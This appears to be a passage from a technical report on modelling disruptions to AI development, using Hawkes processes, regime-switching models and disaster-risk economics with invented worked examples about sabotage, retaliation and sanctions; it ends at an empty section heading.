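A Hawkes process has a background rate, μ, which is the hazard of disruptions that no earlier disruption set off. It also has a kernel, a function that gives the extra hazard from a past disruption at each later moment. Hawkes found explicit solutions for a kernel that decays exponentially, and this remains a common choice:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

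The sum runs over the dates tᵢ of all past disruptions. Each disruption immediately raises the hazard by α, and the increase then fades at rate β, so the average lag between a disruption and those it directly sets off is 1/β. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio, n, the average number of disruptions that one disruption directly sets off. For the exponential kernel, n = α/β.

Suppose μ is 0.5 a year, n is 0.6 and the mean lag is two months. Then β is 6 a year and α is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 a year. Just after a disruption, if no excitation remains from earlier ones, the hazard is 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1 a year. If no other disruption follows, the hazard falls to 1.8 after two months, 0.7 after six months and 0.5 after a year. The chance of another disruption in the month after this disruption is 24%, compared with 4% in a month with no recent disruptions.

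The kernel can take other shapes. Seismologists model aftershocks with a power-law kernel, which fades more slowly than an exponential one. With the exponential kernel above, half of the directly triggered disruptions arrive within about six weeks and only 0.25% take more than a year. With a power-law kernel that has the same median lag, 10% can take more than a year. Hawkes also allowed for a kernel that peaks some time after the event, which would suit retaliation by a government that needs six months to prepare. The hazard would then hardly rise just after the attack, and a target that relaxed after three quiet months would do so before the danger peaked. Kernels with the same area give the same average number of follow-on disruptions, whatever their shape.

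### Spontaneous disruptions and their offspring

Laub and colleagues explain the process as a population. Immigrants arrive at random at the background rate, and everyone, immigrant or native-born, has n children on average. The immigrants are spontaneous disruptions, and the children are disruptions that earlier ones set off. The number of children each has follows a Poisson distribution, so with n = 0.6, about 55% of disruptions directly set off no others.

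The long-run rate follows from counting. Let R be the average number of disruptions a year. Of these, μ are spontaneous and nR have another disruption as their parent, so R = μ + nR, which gives

R = μ/(1 − n)

In the example, this is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 disruptions a year. A spontaneous disruption has on average n children, n² grandchildren and so on, so the average cluster, including the first disruption, has 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) members, or 2.5 here. Both formulas require n to be below 1. The branching ratio is also the share of disruptions triggered by earlier ones, which is 60% in the example.

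Cluster sizes vary widely around the average of 2.5. More than half of the clusters consist of a single disruption, 13% have five or more members and 3.5% have ten or more. A Hawkes process therefore has more quiet years and more very bad years than a Poisson process with the same average rate. After a long calm, the chance of a year without disruption is 61%, against 29% for a Poisson process with 1.25 disruptions a year. Over ten years both produce about 12.5 disruptions on average, but the standard deviation is almost 9 for the Hawkes process and 3.5 for the Poisson process. A forecaster can therefore learn little about the long-run rate from a few quiet years or one very bad year.

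### Clusters with an outside cause

Disruptions can also cluster because an outside cause makes all of them more likely. If a bitter election campaign raised the rate of cyberattacks for six months, the attacks would bunch together even if none provoked another. Hawkes showed that a self-exciting process can have the same average rate and the same correlations over time as a process whose hazard varies for outside reasons, so tests that use only these quantities cannot distinguish them. If the forecaster can observe the outside cause, its correlation with the disruptions helps to distinguish the two explanations.

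The difference matters for policy. If disruptions excite one another as in the example, preventing one also prevents an average of 1.5 later ones, whereas if an outside condition drives them all, preventing one has no effect on the others.

A brief search of arXiv and the web found no published Hawkes model of disruptions to AI development, though one may exist. The nearest application found was *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023), which models attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities. In that model, both earlier attacks and outside events can raise the attack rate, which addresses the ambiguity that Hawkes described. Its data are far richer than any record of attacks on AI projects.

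### Several kinds of disruption that excite one another

A cyberattack may lead to sanctions, and sanctions to counter-sanctions. Hawkes's 1971 paper covers several types of event, each with its own background rate and a kernel for its effect on every other type. The areas under the kernels form a branching matrix.

Sanctions and counter-sanctions can form a growing chain even if neither type excites itself. If a sanction directly sets off 1.5 counter-sanctions on average and a counter-sanction sets off 0.5 further sanctions, each round trip multiplies the number of sanctions by 0.75, so the chain dies out even though one entry in the matrix is above 1. If the 0.5 rises to 0.7, the multiplier becomes 1.05 and the chain tends to grow.

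For any number of types, the spectral radius of the matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) replaces n. The number of events eventually multiplies by this factor from one generation to the next, and the process is stable if the factor is below 1. The table gives an invented matrix for three types. Each row shows the average number of disruptions of each type that one disruption of that row's type directly sets off.

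| One disruption of this type | Cyberattacks set off | Sanctions set off | Counter-sanctions set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sanction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Counter-sanction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The spectral radius is about 0.65, so the process is stable. Inverting the identity matrix minus this matrix gives the average cluster that each type starts. A spontaneous cyberattack leads to 2.8 disruptions, including itself, and a spontaneous sanction to 3.1. The sanction does less immediate damage but starts the larger cluster, because it feeds directly into the exchange of sanctions and counter-sanctions. If 0.3 cyberattacks and 0.2 sanctions occur spontaneously each year, the long-run total is 1.46 disruptions a year, almost three times the spontaneous rate.

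Escalation can also run mainly in one direction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) describes states moving from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks and, in dire circumstances, to broader hostilities. Suppose each event on this ladder sets off an average of 0.2 events one step higher and none lower. A single covert sabotage then leads to an average of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 outbreaks of broader hostilities. If each event also sets off 0.3 events on its own step, the figure rises to 0.12, because repetition gives every step more chances to lead to the next. Without a path back down, the process is stable as long as each event sets off fewer than one event on its own step on average, however many it sets off on the step above. If hostilities also caused new covert sabotage, stability would depend on the links between steps too.

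### What a retaliation probability leaves out

If each attack, including a retaliatory one, provokes at most one retaliation, with probability p, then it directly triggers p further attacks on average, so the branching ratio n equals p. A 40% chance of retaliation gives n = 0.4 and an average cluster of 1.67 attacks. If the target and its ally each have a 40% chance of retaliating, n is 0.8 and the average cluster has 5 attacks.

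The two sides may retaliate at different rates. If one retaliates against 90% of attacks and the other against 40%, the spectral radius is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A cluster averages about three attacks if the first hits the side that retaliates more often, and 2.2 if it hits the other. Limiting each attack to one reply makes very long chains rarer. With n = 0.6, 1% of clusters reach ten attacks, compared with 3.5% when the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution.

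This reading leaves out deterrence, since an attacker who expects retaliation may not attack at all. In a Hawkes process, a higher chance of retaliation raises n without changing the background rate, so it always produces more attacks. The table extends the earlier sabotage example, in which a laggard considers an attack four times a year, to other chances of retaliation.

| Chance of retaliation | Spontaneous attacks a year, with deterrence | All attacks a year, with deterrence | All attacks a year if spontaneous attacks stay at 3.3 |
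|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

The Hawkes model with a constant background rate gets the direction of the effect wrong. A forecaster can fix this by making μ decrease with n, but needs a model of the attacker's choices to determine by how much.

A threat can also deter without any disruption occurring, as under mutual assured AI malfunction. The Hawkes hazard depends only on past disruptions, so it doesn't respond to a new threat or rise when a government expects an attack and is about to strike first.

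Deterrence also distorts the record. Suppose half of the possible targets would retaliate with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and attackers know which are which. If they attack only the targets less likely to retaliate, the branching ratio estimated from the record would be about 0.2, and clusters would average about 1.25 attacks. Someone who then mistakenly attacks a target from the other half could start a cluster four times as large on average, if both sides in that conflict retaliate 80% of the time.

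### Excitation that depends on conditions

An attack on an AI project might provoke little response while AI is weak and a severe one when a decisive lead is at stake. A forecaster can represent this by making the background rate, the branching ratio or both increase with capability. The choice affects the pattern of disruptions even when the average is the same. In the first example, either doubling μ to 1 a year or raising n from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the long-run rate to 2.5 disruptions a year. Doubling μ leaves the average cluster at 2.5 disruptions and lowers the chance of a year without disruptions after a long calm from 61% to 37%. Raising n doubles the average cluster to 5 and leaves that chance at 61%.

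*State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling* (Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen, 2018) presents a model in which the state right after an event determines how strongly that event excites later ones. Each event can also change the state, with probabilities that depend on the type of event. The paper applies the model to a stock exchange's order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders. New orders change the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the gap affects how strongly orders set off further orders.

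For AI, the states could be "clear lead" and "close race". If a disruption has a branching ratio of 0.2 when it leaves the leader clearly ahead and 0.7 when it leaves the race close, an act of sabotage with a 50% chance of wiping out a clear lead directly triggers 0.45 further disruptions on average. The model does not fit AI perfectly, because its state changes only when an event happens, but capability also rises between disruptions. One remedy is to count the release of a stronger AI model as a type of event that changes the state but does no damage itself.

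Sfendourakis and Muni Toke (2021), in *LOB modeling using Hawkes processes with a state-dependent factor*, multiply the whole Hawkes hazard by a factor that depends on the current state:

λ(t) = [μ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))] × e^(θX(t))

Here X(t) is the state and θ measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. In the first example, the hazard two months after an isolated disruption is 1.8 a year. If the state then changes so that the factor doubles, the hazard jumps to 3.6. In Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen's version it stays at 1.8, because the excitation from a disruption depends on the state when the disruption happened. Their version suits a grievance whose strength depends on conditions at the time of the attack, while the multiplicative version suits a government that has not yet decided whether to retaliate and will judge by conditions when it decides.

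Evidence from markets is divided on whether stress raises the branching ratio. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen found stronger excitation in the order book for Intel shares when it was out of balance. *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (Jhabli, AlSkaif and colleagues, 2026) studies Dutch electricity trading and lets the background rates depend on the state as well. Under stress, the typical background rate was 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as in calm periods, depending on the type of order. The average spectral radius stayed around 0.9 in all states and did not rise under stress. Neither market resembles a rivalry between governments, but the electricity result shows that disruptions can become more frequent as tension grows without a higher branching ratio.

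A branching ratio can also appear to change over the years. According to Laub and colleagues, Filimonov and Sornette estimated that the ratio for stock price changes rose from 0.3 in 1998 to 0.7 in 2007, which would have raised the average cluster from 1.4 to 3.3 price changes. A later critique found that their handling of times recorded only to the nearest second had biased the estimates.

### When the branching ratio passes 1

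Suppose the branching ratio grows with the capability level as

n = 0.3 · e^(0.2A)

It starts at 0.3 when A = 0 and rises by about 22% with each unit of A, so it passes 1 at A = 6.02. The numbers are invented. The table assumes that capability stays at the given level and that the mean lag is two months, as before.

| Capability level, A | Branching ratio, n | Average cluster size after one year | Average final cluster size |
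|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 6.9 | 252 |
| 7 | 1.22 | 16 | infinite |
| 8 | 1.49 | 54 | infinite |

The final cluster size changes abruptly near A = 6, but the size after one year rises smoothly. Someone living through the transition would notice more and longer chains of retaliation, but no sudden break at n = 1.

Even when the average cluster size is infinite, two thirds of clusters die out by themselves at A = 7, and 43% do at A = 8. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen prove that their model cannot produce infinitely many disruptions in a finite time if the kernel has a maximum height, whatever the branching ratio. They give the general theory in *Hybrid marked point processes* (2018).

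Raising the branching ratio above 1 also has no effect on the timing of the first disruption. After a long calm at A = 8, the hazard is still the background rate of 0.5 a year, and the chance of a year without a disruption is 61%. A long calm at a high capability level is therefore weak evidence that the branching ratio is low.

The expected rate of disruptions grows exponentially at β(n − 1) a year while the branching ratio n is above 1. At A = 7, with a mean lag of two months, it doubles about every six months. With a mean lag of two years, it would take more than six years to double, and other things would probably have changed by then. The speed of retaliation therefore matters as much as the branching ratio, and automated cyberattacks might shorten the lag.

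Capability may also pass through the critical level too quickly for the long-run formulas to apply. If A rises by one unit a year from 4, and the excitation from each disruption depends on the value of A at the time, the expected rate is 1.5 disruptions a year at A = 4, 1.9 at A = 5, 3.6 at A = 6 and 11 at A = 7. The long-run formula gives 126 a year at A = 6, but the process would have to stay at that level for decades to reach that rate.

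Sfendourakis and Muni Toke found a similar problem in data from 36 stocks on the Paris exchange, where the fitted branching ratio went above 1 for short periods. They conjecture that the process stays stable if the ratio returns below 1 often enough, and their simulations support this, but they offer no proof. Their state variables stay between −1 and 1, so the market can return to normal. Capability has no such limit, and a branching ratio that rises with it would stay above 1 unless something else brought it down.

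The disruptions themselves might do so. If A would otherwise grow by one unit a year and each disruption sets it back by 0.2 units, five disruptions a year cancel all progress. At a background rate of 0.5 a year, the long-run rate reaches five a year when n is 0.9, which happens at A = 5.5. By this rough calculation, capability would on average stall before the branching ratio reached 1. Real paths would vary widely around that average, because clusters would cause large setbacks and quiet periods would let A climb past 5.5.

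### Disruptions that lower later risk

A disruption can also make the next one less likely. Laub and colleagues call a process self-regulating if each event lowers the hazard, and give the example of a driver who slows down after a speeding ticket. For AI projects, there are at least three ways this could happen:

- Sabotage slows the leader, so its rivals have less to fear.
- The attacker uses up its means. A secret software flaw may work only once, because the victim then repairs it.
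- The disruption frightens both sides into a settlement.

A standard Hawkes process cannot represent any of these, because its kernel can never be negative. Suppose the background rate is 0.5 a year and each disruption lowers the hazard by 0.3. One disruption would leave the hazard at 0.2, and a second soon afterwards would take it to −0.1, which is impossible. The population interpretation fails too, since a disruption cannot trigger a negative number of others. Hawkes accepted that a model in which negative values are very unlikely might be a useful approximation, but that would exclude frequent disruptions or strong inhibition.

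A nonlinear Hawkes process avoids the problem by passing the sum of past effects through a function that is never negative. For instance, each disruption could cut the hazard by 40%, an effect that fades over time. Two disruptions in quick succession would take the hazard from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.18. However, the formulas for cluster size and long-run rate no longer apply, so the forecaster usually has to simulate the process.

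If an attacker uses up its means as it strikes, the forecaster can model the remaining stock directly. For example, if an attacker knows three secret flaws and each unused flaw adds 0.2 a year to the hazard, the hazard starts at 0.6 a year and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and then zero as the flaws are used. This attacker can strike at most three times unless it finds new flaws, whereas a Hawkes process puts no upper limit on the number of attacks.

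Settlements fit a renewal Hawkes process, in which the background rate restarts at certain moments. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (Cui, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) develops versions for maintaining machines whose failures cause other failures, including one in which events outside the process determine when the background rate restarts. A summit between governments could be such an event. If the background rate is zero just after a summit and rises by 0.2 a year with each year that passes, the chance of at least one spontaneous disruption in five years is 92% without another summit and 39% with a summit every year. The restart doesn't affect excitation from recent disruptions, so a summit held a week after an attack would leave the immediate risk of retaliation almost unchanged.

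The state-dependent models suit sabotage that slows the leader. Jhabli and colleagues' version suits it particularly well because its background rate depends on the state. An attack could move the race from "clear lead", with a background rate of 0.5 a year, to "close race", with a rate of 0.1. The same attack could lower the hazard of further sabotage and raise the hazard of retaliation by the victim.

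A single branching ratio would combine these effects. If, on average, an act of sabotage triggers 0.6 acts of retaliation and prevents 0.4 further acts of sabotage, the net effect is 0.2 extra disruptions, and a forecaster might conclude that disruptions hardly affect one another. If the leader then built enough spare capacity that sabotage no longer slowed it, but still retaliated as often, the branching ratio would rise to 0.6 and the average cluster would double from 1.25 to 2.5 disruptions.

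## Switching between calm and tense periods

Relations between two governments can turn bad for a year without any attack and then improve. An attack is more likely during that year, even though no earlier disruption raised the danger. Regime-switching models describe such periods by assigning a different hazard rate to each regime, such as "calm" or "tense", and specifying how often one gives way to another.

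### How to infer a hidden regime

The standard switching model comes from economics. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) models the average growth rate of American national output as jumping at random moments between a positive and a negative value. Economists cannot see these jumps and have to infer them from the output figures. Hamilton found that shifts to negative growth recur throughout the postwar business cycle, and suggested that economists could use them to define recessions objectively. He also found that a typical recession left output permanently 3% lower.

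Hamilton (2005) explains in *Regime-Switching Models* that refitting an equation with a lower average after growth drops doesn't show what caused the drop or whether it will last. He therefore models switches between regimes as a Markov chain, in which the chance of switching depends only on the current regime. A permanent change is the special case where the chance of switching back is zero.

The inference has two steps, which the economist repeats for each new observation:

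1. Take the previous probability of each regime and adjust it for the chance that the regime has switched since.
2. Multiply each probability by how likely the new observation is under that regime, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

### Disruptions in two regimes

The same idea applied to events gives the Markov-modulated Poisson process, whose event rate switches with a Markov chain. The rate is constant within each regime, so a high-rate regime produces a burst of events. According to *A Statistical Procedure for Fitting Markov-Modulated Poisson Processes*, engineers use it for communications traffic with fluctuating arrival rates.

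Suppose the hazard of a disruption is 0.02 a year in calm periods and 0.5 a year in tense ones. Relations turn tense at a rate of 0.25 a year and calm again at a rate of 1 a year, so calm periods last four years on average and tense periods last one. In the long run, relations are tense 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20% of the time. The mean hazard is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116 a year, and 86% of disruptions happen in tense periods.

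A forecaster who can't observe the regime starts with a 20% probability that relations are tense. A disruption raises this probability to 86% and the estimated hazard from 0.116 to 0.43 a year. If a year then passes without another disruption, the probability falls to 33%. It never falls below 15%, however long the quiet lasts, because relations may have turned tense recently without yet causing a disruption.

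We can calculate the chance of a disruption exactly, using a matrix that *The functionalities of LaMa*, a guide to a statistical software package, gives for this process. The chance of no disruption in t years is

δ · e^((Q − Λ)t) · 1

Here δ holds today's probabilities of the two regimes, Q holds the switching rates, Λ holds the two hazard rates and 1 is a column of ones. The last column of the table shows the chance if today's regime never changed.

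| Regime today | Chance of a disruption within one year | Within five years | Within five years if the regime never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5.5% | 34% | 9.5% |
| Tense | 27% | 53% | 92% |
| Unknown (20% chance of tense) | 9.9% | 38% | 26% |

Someone who assumes that the current period will last underestimates the five-year risk by a factor of more than three if the period is calm, and puts it at 92% instead of 53% if the period is tense.

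### Why the mean hazard overstates the chance of a disruption

A constant hazard of 0.116 a year gives a 44% chance of at least one disruption in five years. The regime model has the same mean hazard and the same average of 0.58 disruptions, but gives only a 38% chance. As with the rival whose hazard was either zero or 10% a year, uncertainty about the hazard makes a quiet five years more likely. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a curve that bends upwards, such as e^(−x), is at least as high as its value at the average x.

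The effect is largest when regimes never change. The chance of a disruption within five years is then 26%, the average of 9.5% for a calm world and 92% for a tense one, weighted 80% and 20%. A tense world averages 2.5 disruptions in that time, but only the first affects the chance of having any.

The size of the effect depends on how long calm and tense periods last compared with the length of the forecast. In every row of the table, relations are tense 20% of the time and the mean hazard is 0.116 per year.

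| Average length of calm and tense periods | Chance of at least one disruption in five years | Average number of disruptions if any happen |
|---|---|---|
| No regimes, constant hazard | 44% | 1.3 |
| 5 months and 5 weeks | 43% | 1.3 |
| 4 years and 1 year | 38% | 1.5 |
| 40 years and 10 years | 29% | 2.0 |
| Regimes never change | 26% | 2.2 |

The mean hazard is a good approximation for a five-year forecast when tense periods are short diplomatic crises. A cold war that lasts a decade makes five years without a disruption more likely than the mean hazard implies, but it also makes further disruptions more likely once one has occurred. A project that plans for only one disruption could then have too few spare chips for a second.

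### When capability makes tension more frequent

AI capability could make relations turn tense more often without changing the hazard in either regime. In the illustration, when the rate of entry to the tense regime rises from 0.25 to 1 a year, the share of time spent in it rises to 50% and the mean hazard to 0.26 a year. The chance of a disruption within five years of a calm start rises from 34% to 65%.

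Economists call this kind of model a switching model with time-varying transition probabilities. EViews' *User's Guide*, the manual of a statistics program, traces it to two works from 1994, one by Diebold, Lee and Weinbach and one by Filardo. Both use two regimes and make the chance of switching a logistic function of some observed variable z:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(c₀ + c₁z)))

The logistic function keeps p between 0 and 1. If c₁ is zero, the chance of switching is constant. Filardo (1993), in *Business cycle phases and their transitional dynamics*, found that many of the economic variables driving this chance help predict when expansions and recessions will end.

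Estima, a statistical software company, re-estimated Filardo's model on monthly industrial production from 1948 to 1991. It used a reconstructed data set because Filardo's 1994 results contain clear errors and nobody can reproduce them from the data he supplied. By Estima's coefficients, an expansion has a 1.2% chance of turning into a recession in a given month if an index of leading indicators did not change the month before, a 6.5% chance if the index fell by 1%, and a 0.2% chance if it rose by 1%.

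For AI, z could be the capability level, A. In the next table, relations turn tense at an illustrative rate of 0.25 × A per year, and the other numbers are the same as before.

| Capability level, A | Relations turn tense, times per calm year | Share of time tense | Mean hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.26 |
| 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.40 |

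The mean hazard levels off as A rises because it cannot exceed the hazard of the tense regime. A smooth curve fitted to it would be close to the saturating form of state-dependent hazard. But the two models give different hazards for individual years. In the switching model, a year that stays calm is as safe at A = 16 as at A = 1.

A pause would remove the provoked risk at once if the hazard depended directly on the speed of progress. If speed instead determines how often relations turn tense, a pause prevents new tense periods but does not end the current one. In the illustration, a government that pauses during a tense period still faces a 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 33% chance of a disruption before calm returns.

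One difficulty in estimating such a model is that the data contain relatively few switches. Hamilton wrote in 2005 that most applications kept the chances of switching constant for this reason. In the illustration, relations turn tense about once every five years, so a record as long as the Cold War would contain about eight or nine tense periods.

The other difficulty is that tension may affect capability. Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, shows that the usual estimation method is valid if, given the observed outcomes, the variable driving the switching is uncorrelated with the hidden regime. Governments that feel threatened may spend more on AI, which would violate this condition. Using last year's capability may not help, because the regime could already have influenced it. Filardo's remedy is to estimate both processes together, which for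 AI would require a model of how tension affects investment.

### A shared cause or a chain reaction

Disruptions in the same tense period cluster because they share a cause, whereas in a self-exciting process they cluster because one causes the next. In both models, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard jumps after a disruption.

Hawkes showed that a regime-switching process and a self-exciting process can have the same average rate and the same correlations over time. The Hawkes process that matches the two-regime illustration on both measures has a background rate of 0.094 a year, a branching ratio of 0.19 and a mean lag of just under eight months. Telling the two kinds of process apart requires more refined statistical tests or outside evidence, such as diplomats' accounts of when relations soured.

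The right intervention depends on which model is true. In this Hawkes process, an agreement that ruled out all retaliation would cut the average rate of disruptions from 0.116 to 0.094 a year. In the regime model, the agreement would not change the rate, because the tension that produces the disruptions would continue.

In the regime model, diplomacy that halved the average length of tense periods would cut the mean hazard from 0.116 to 0.073. Halving how often relations turn tense would have the same effect, because the share of time spent in tense periods depends only on the ratio of the two switching rates. The Hawkes process has no tense periods to shorten, so in that model diplomacy would lower the hazard only if it made governments less likely to retaliate.

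The best time to protect a project also depends on the model. Suppose a laboratory can maintain its strictest security measures, such as cutting its networks off from the internet, only 20% of the time. If switches between calm and tense regimes drive the disruptions and the laboratory can recognise tension from the news, it can have these measures in place for 86% of disruptions. It should introduce them before any disruption occurs. If each disruption instead makes others more likely, the laboratory gets no such warning from the news, and the measures are most useful in the months after an attack.

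### When a disruption starts a "hot" state

Both mechanisms may operate together, since an attack can itself turn calm relations tense. *Modeling Event Dynamics by Self-Exciting Processes with Random Memory* (Peng, Hu and Swartz, 2026) combines them in a model of corner kicks in football. A defender who deflects a corner out of play gives away another, but only about 10% of corners belong to such a quick cluster. In the model, each event starts a "hot" state that has its own hazard and lasts for a random length of time. An observer can see when the hot state starts but not when it ends. If another event happens before it ends, the hot state starts again.

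Suppose the hazard of a disruption is normally 0.02 a year but rises to 0.5 for exactly one year after any disruption. Each disruption then has a 39% chance of being followed by another within that year, and the average cluster has 1.65 disruptions. The first illustration used the same two hazard rates, but here the average is 0.032 disruptions a year instead of 0.116, because relations cannot turn tense without a disruption.

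In this model, ten attacks in quick succession leave the hazard at 0.5, just as one does, so every cluster eventually ends. In a Hawkes process, each attack would raise the hazard further. Clusters can still be long in this model. If the hot hazard is 3 a year, a hot year has only a 5% chance of passing without a disruption, and the average cluster has 20 disruptions.

If every hot state lasts exactly one year, the chance of a follow-on disruption is 39%. If the length instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, the chance falls to 33%, again because of Jensen's inequality. Peng and colleagues also allow the hazard to be lower in the hot state than outside it. For AI projects, this could describe a cooling-off period after an attack that frightened both sides.

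Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen distinguish their model, in which events change the state, from regime-switching Hawkes models, in which the state evolves independently of events. International relations probably change in both ways. In the first illustration, suppose that any disruption in a calm period also turned relations tense. Relations would then turn tense at a rate of 0.27 a year instead of 0.25, and the share of time they are tense would rise only from 20% to 21%, because disruptions are rare in calm periods. The effect is larger if disruptions prolong existing tension. If relations took an average of two more years to calm down after the first disruption in a tense period, instead of one, the average tense period would last 16 months and the mean hazard would rise to 0.14.

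### Disaster risk in macroeconomics

Some macroeconomists use a changing hazard rate to explain stock prices. Shares have earned far more on average than government bills, and ordinary changes in consumption seem too small to justify the difference. One explanation is a small probability of an economic disaster like the Great Depression, in which shares lose much of their value just when people most need money. Investors then demand a high average return on shares, even in years when no disaster happens.

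A constant probability of disaster can explain a high average return on shares, but not why their prices fluctuate so much. Wachter (2013), in *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, therefore lets the probability vary over time. When it rises, investors pay less for shares, so prices fall even without a disaster. Prices recover if the probability returns to normal, so low prices help to predict high returns. Wachter found that the model also depends on recursive preferences, which separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift spending over time.

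*Disasters Risk and Business Cycles* (Gourio, 2009) adds the same risk to a model of production and investment. In the model, a constant probability of disaster does not affect the path of output or investment, but an increase in the perceived probability makes investment collapse and causes a recession. The yield on safe assets also falls because more people want to hold them.

If the same mechanism applied to AI, a rising hazard of sabotage would slow progress before any sabotage happened, because investors would build fewer data centres. Takeoff models that leave out disruptions would then overestimate the speed of progress even in runs where no disruption happens.

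Gourio inferred the probability of disaster from asset prices and fed it into his model, where variation in this probability accounted for a significant share of business cycles, especially sharp downturns such as the last quarter of 2008. To see how the inference works, suppose a contract costs 6 cents and pays 1 dollar if a disaster happens this year. If investors did not mind risk, the probability of disaster would be about 6%, ignoring interest. But a dollar is worth more in a disaster, when people are poor, so the true probability must be lower. The difference depends on how far consumption is expected to fall and on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike risk.

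| Fall in consumption in a disaster | Relative risk aversion | Probability implied by a price of 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 6% |
| 30% | 3 | 2% |
| 30% | 5 | 1% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.2% |

The same price is therefore consistent with probabilities that differ by a factor of 30. A change in the price could reflect a change in the probability, in the expected damage or in people's attitude to risk. Gourio showed that, in his model, a change in the probability of disaster has the same observable effects as a change in people's preferences, so a good fit to the data is weak evidence that the probability changed.

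Huang, Jin and Zhou, in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, estimated the probability from national accounts rather than asset prices, using data from 42 countries going back to 1833. Their estimates for the world and for single countries fit the historical record of disasters well. Their model matches the average return on shares with a relative risk aversion of about 5, which is significantly lower than previous estimates. This approach avoids the circularity of using prices to estimate a probability that is then used to explain them, but it needs a long record with many disasters. No such record exists for disruptions to AI, and their probability is also hard to estimate from a chip company's share price, which reflects demand for its products, competition and interest rates as well.

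In *Learning with Rare Disasters* (Wachter and Zhu, 2024), investors also have to estimate the probability of a disaster, because they cannot observe it directly. They raise their estimate after a disaster and can rationally believe for years that the risk is high when it is low. Similarly, in the two-regime illustration, the probability of tension is still 33% after a quiet year, even if relations calmed down within weeks. Such a belief can also change the hazard, because a government that wrongly thinks relations are still tense may prepare an attack of its own. The first disruption would then have helped to cause the second, even if at first the two were linked only by a shared cause.

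## The parameters and how to estimate them

The hazard rates, branching ratios and setbacks in the examples so far are invented. A forecaster who wants real values has to estimate them from a short record of disruptions, from comparable rivalries or from expert judgement. The table lists the models' parameters.

| Parameter | Unit | Model that needs it | What could inform it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate, μ | Disruptions per year | All of them | Counts of past disruptions |
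| Sensitivity to level, a | None | State-dependent hazard | Dates of disruptions set against a capability index |
| Sensitivity to speed, b | None | State-dependent hazard | Periods of faster and slower progress |
| Sensitivity to perceived lead | Per month of lead | Preventive attack | Intelligence assessments, leaders' statements, archives |
| Branching ratio, n | Disruptions per disruption | Hawkes process | Clusters of attacks, evidence about motives |
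| Decay time, 1/β | Months | Hawkes process | Time from attack to retaliation |
| Regime entry and exit rates | Switches per year | Regime switching | Diplomatic history |
| Detection delay | Months | Races with sabotage | Dates of intrusions and of their discovery |
| Severity | Money, lives or computing power | Any simulation | Insurance claims, accident reports |
| Setback | Months of progress | Any simulation | Delivery times for chips, time to repeat a training run |

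In the state-dependent formula, the constant c replaces μ. Severity and setback matter only after a disruption has happened, so a forecaster can estimate them separately, sometimes from much better data. For example, a chip maker knows how long a replacement order takes, whatever destroyed the original chips.

### The likelihood of a record

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the actual record most probable. For events in time, the calculation has three steps:

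1. Divide the period into very short slices. The chance of a disruption in the slice at time t is λ(t) times the length of the slice.
2. Multiply these chances for the slices that contain disruptions. Then multiply by the chance that nothing happened in all the others, which is e to the minus the cumulative hazard.
3. Take the logarithm, and drop the length of the slices because it does not depend on the parameters.

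The result is

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The sum increases with the hazard on the dates when disruptions happened. The integral, which is subtracted, increases with the hazard over the whole period, so raising λ everywhere does not always improve the fit. The formula also holds for a Hawkes process, where λ depends on earlier disruptions, and for hidden regimes, where λ is the average of the regimes' hazards weighted by their current probabilities.

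Suppose five disruptions happen in ten years, after 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9.5 years. With a constant hazard λ, the log-likelihood is 5 log λ − 10λ, which is highest at λ = 0.5 a year, where it equals −8.47. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to time, λ = kt, its integral over the ten years is 50k, the best value of k is 0.1 and the log-likelihood is −7.93. The record is e^0.53 ≈ 1.7 times as probable under the rising hazard as under the constant one. This is weak evidence for a rising hazard, even though only one disruption falls in the first four years. If the hazard really did rise in proportion to time, a ten-year record would need about 16 disruptions, on average, for that ratio to reach 20.

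In a state-dependent Hawkes model, disruptions change the state and the state changes the hazard, but the two effects can still be estimated separately. Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen prove that the log-likelihood splits into one part that contains only the hazard and another that contains only the chances of moving between states. The best estimate of each chance is the share of disruptions in the starting state that caused that move. If three of five attacks during a clear lead turned it into a close race, the estimate is 60%. With so few attacks, the 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%.

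### What a handful of disruptions can establish

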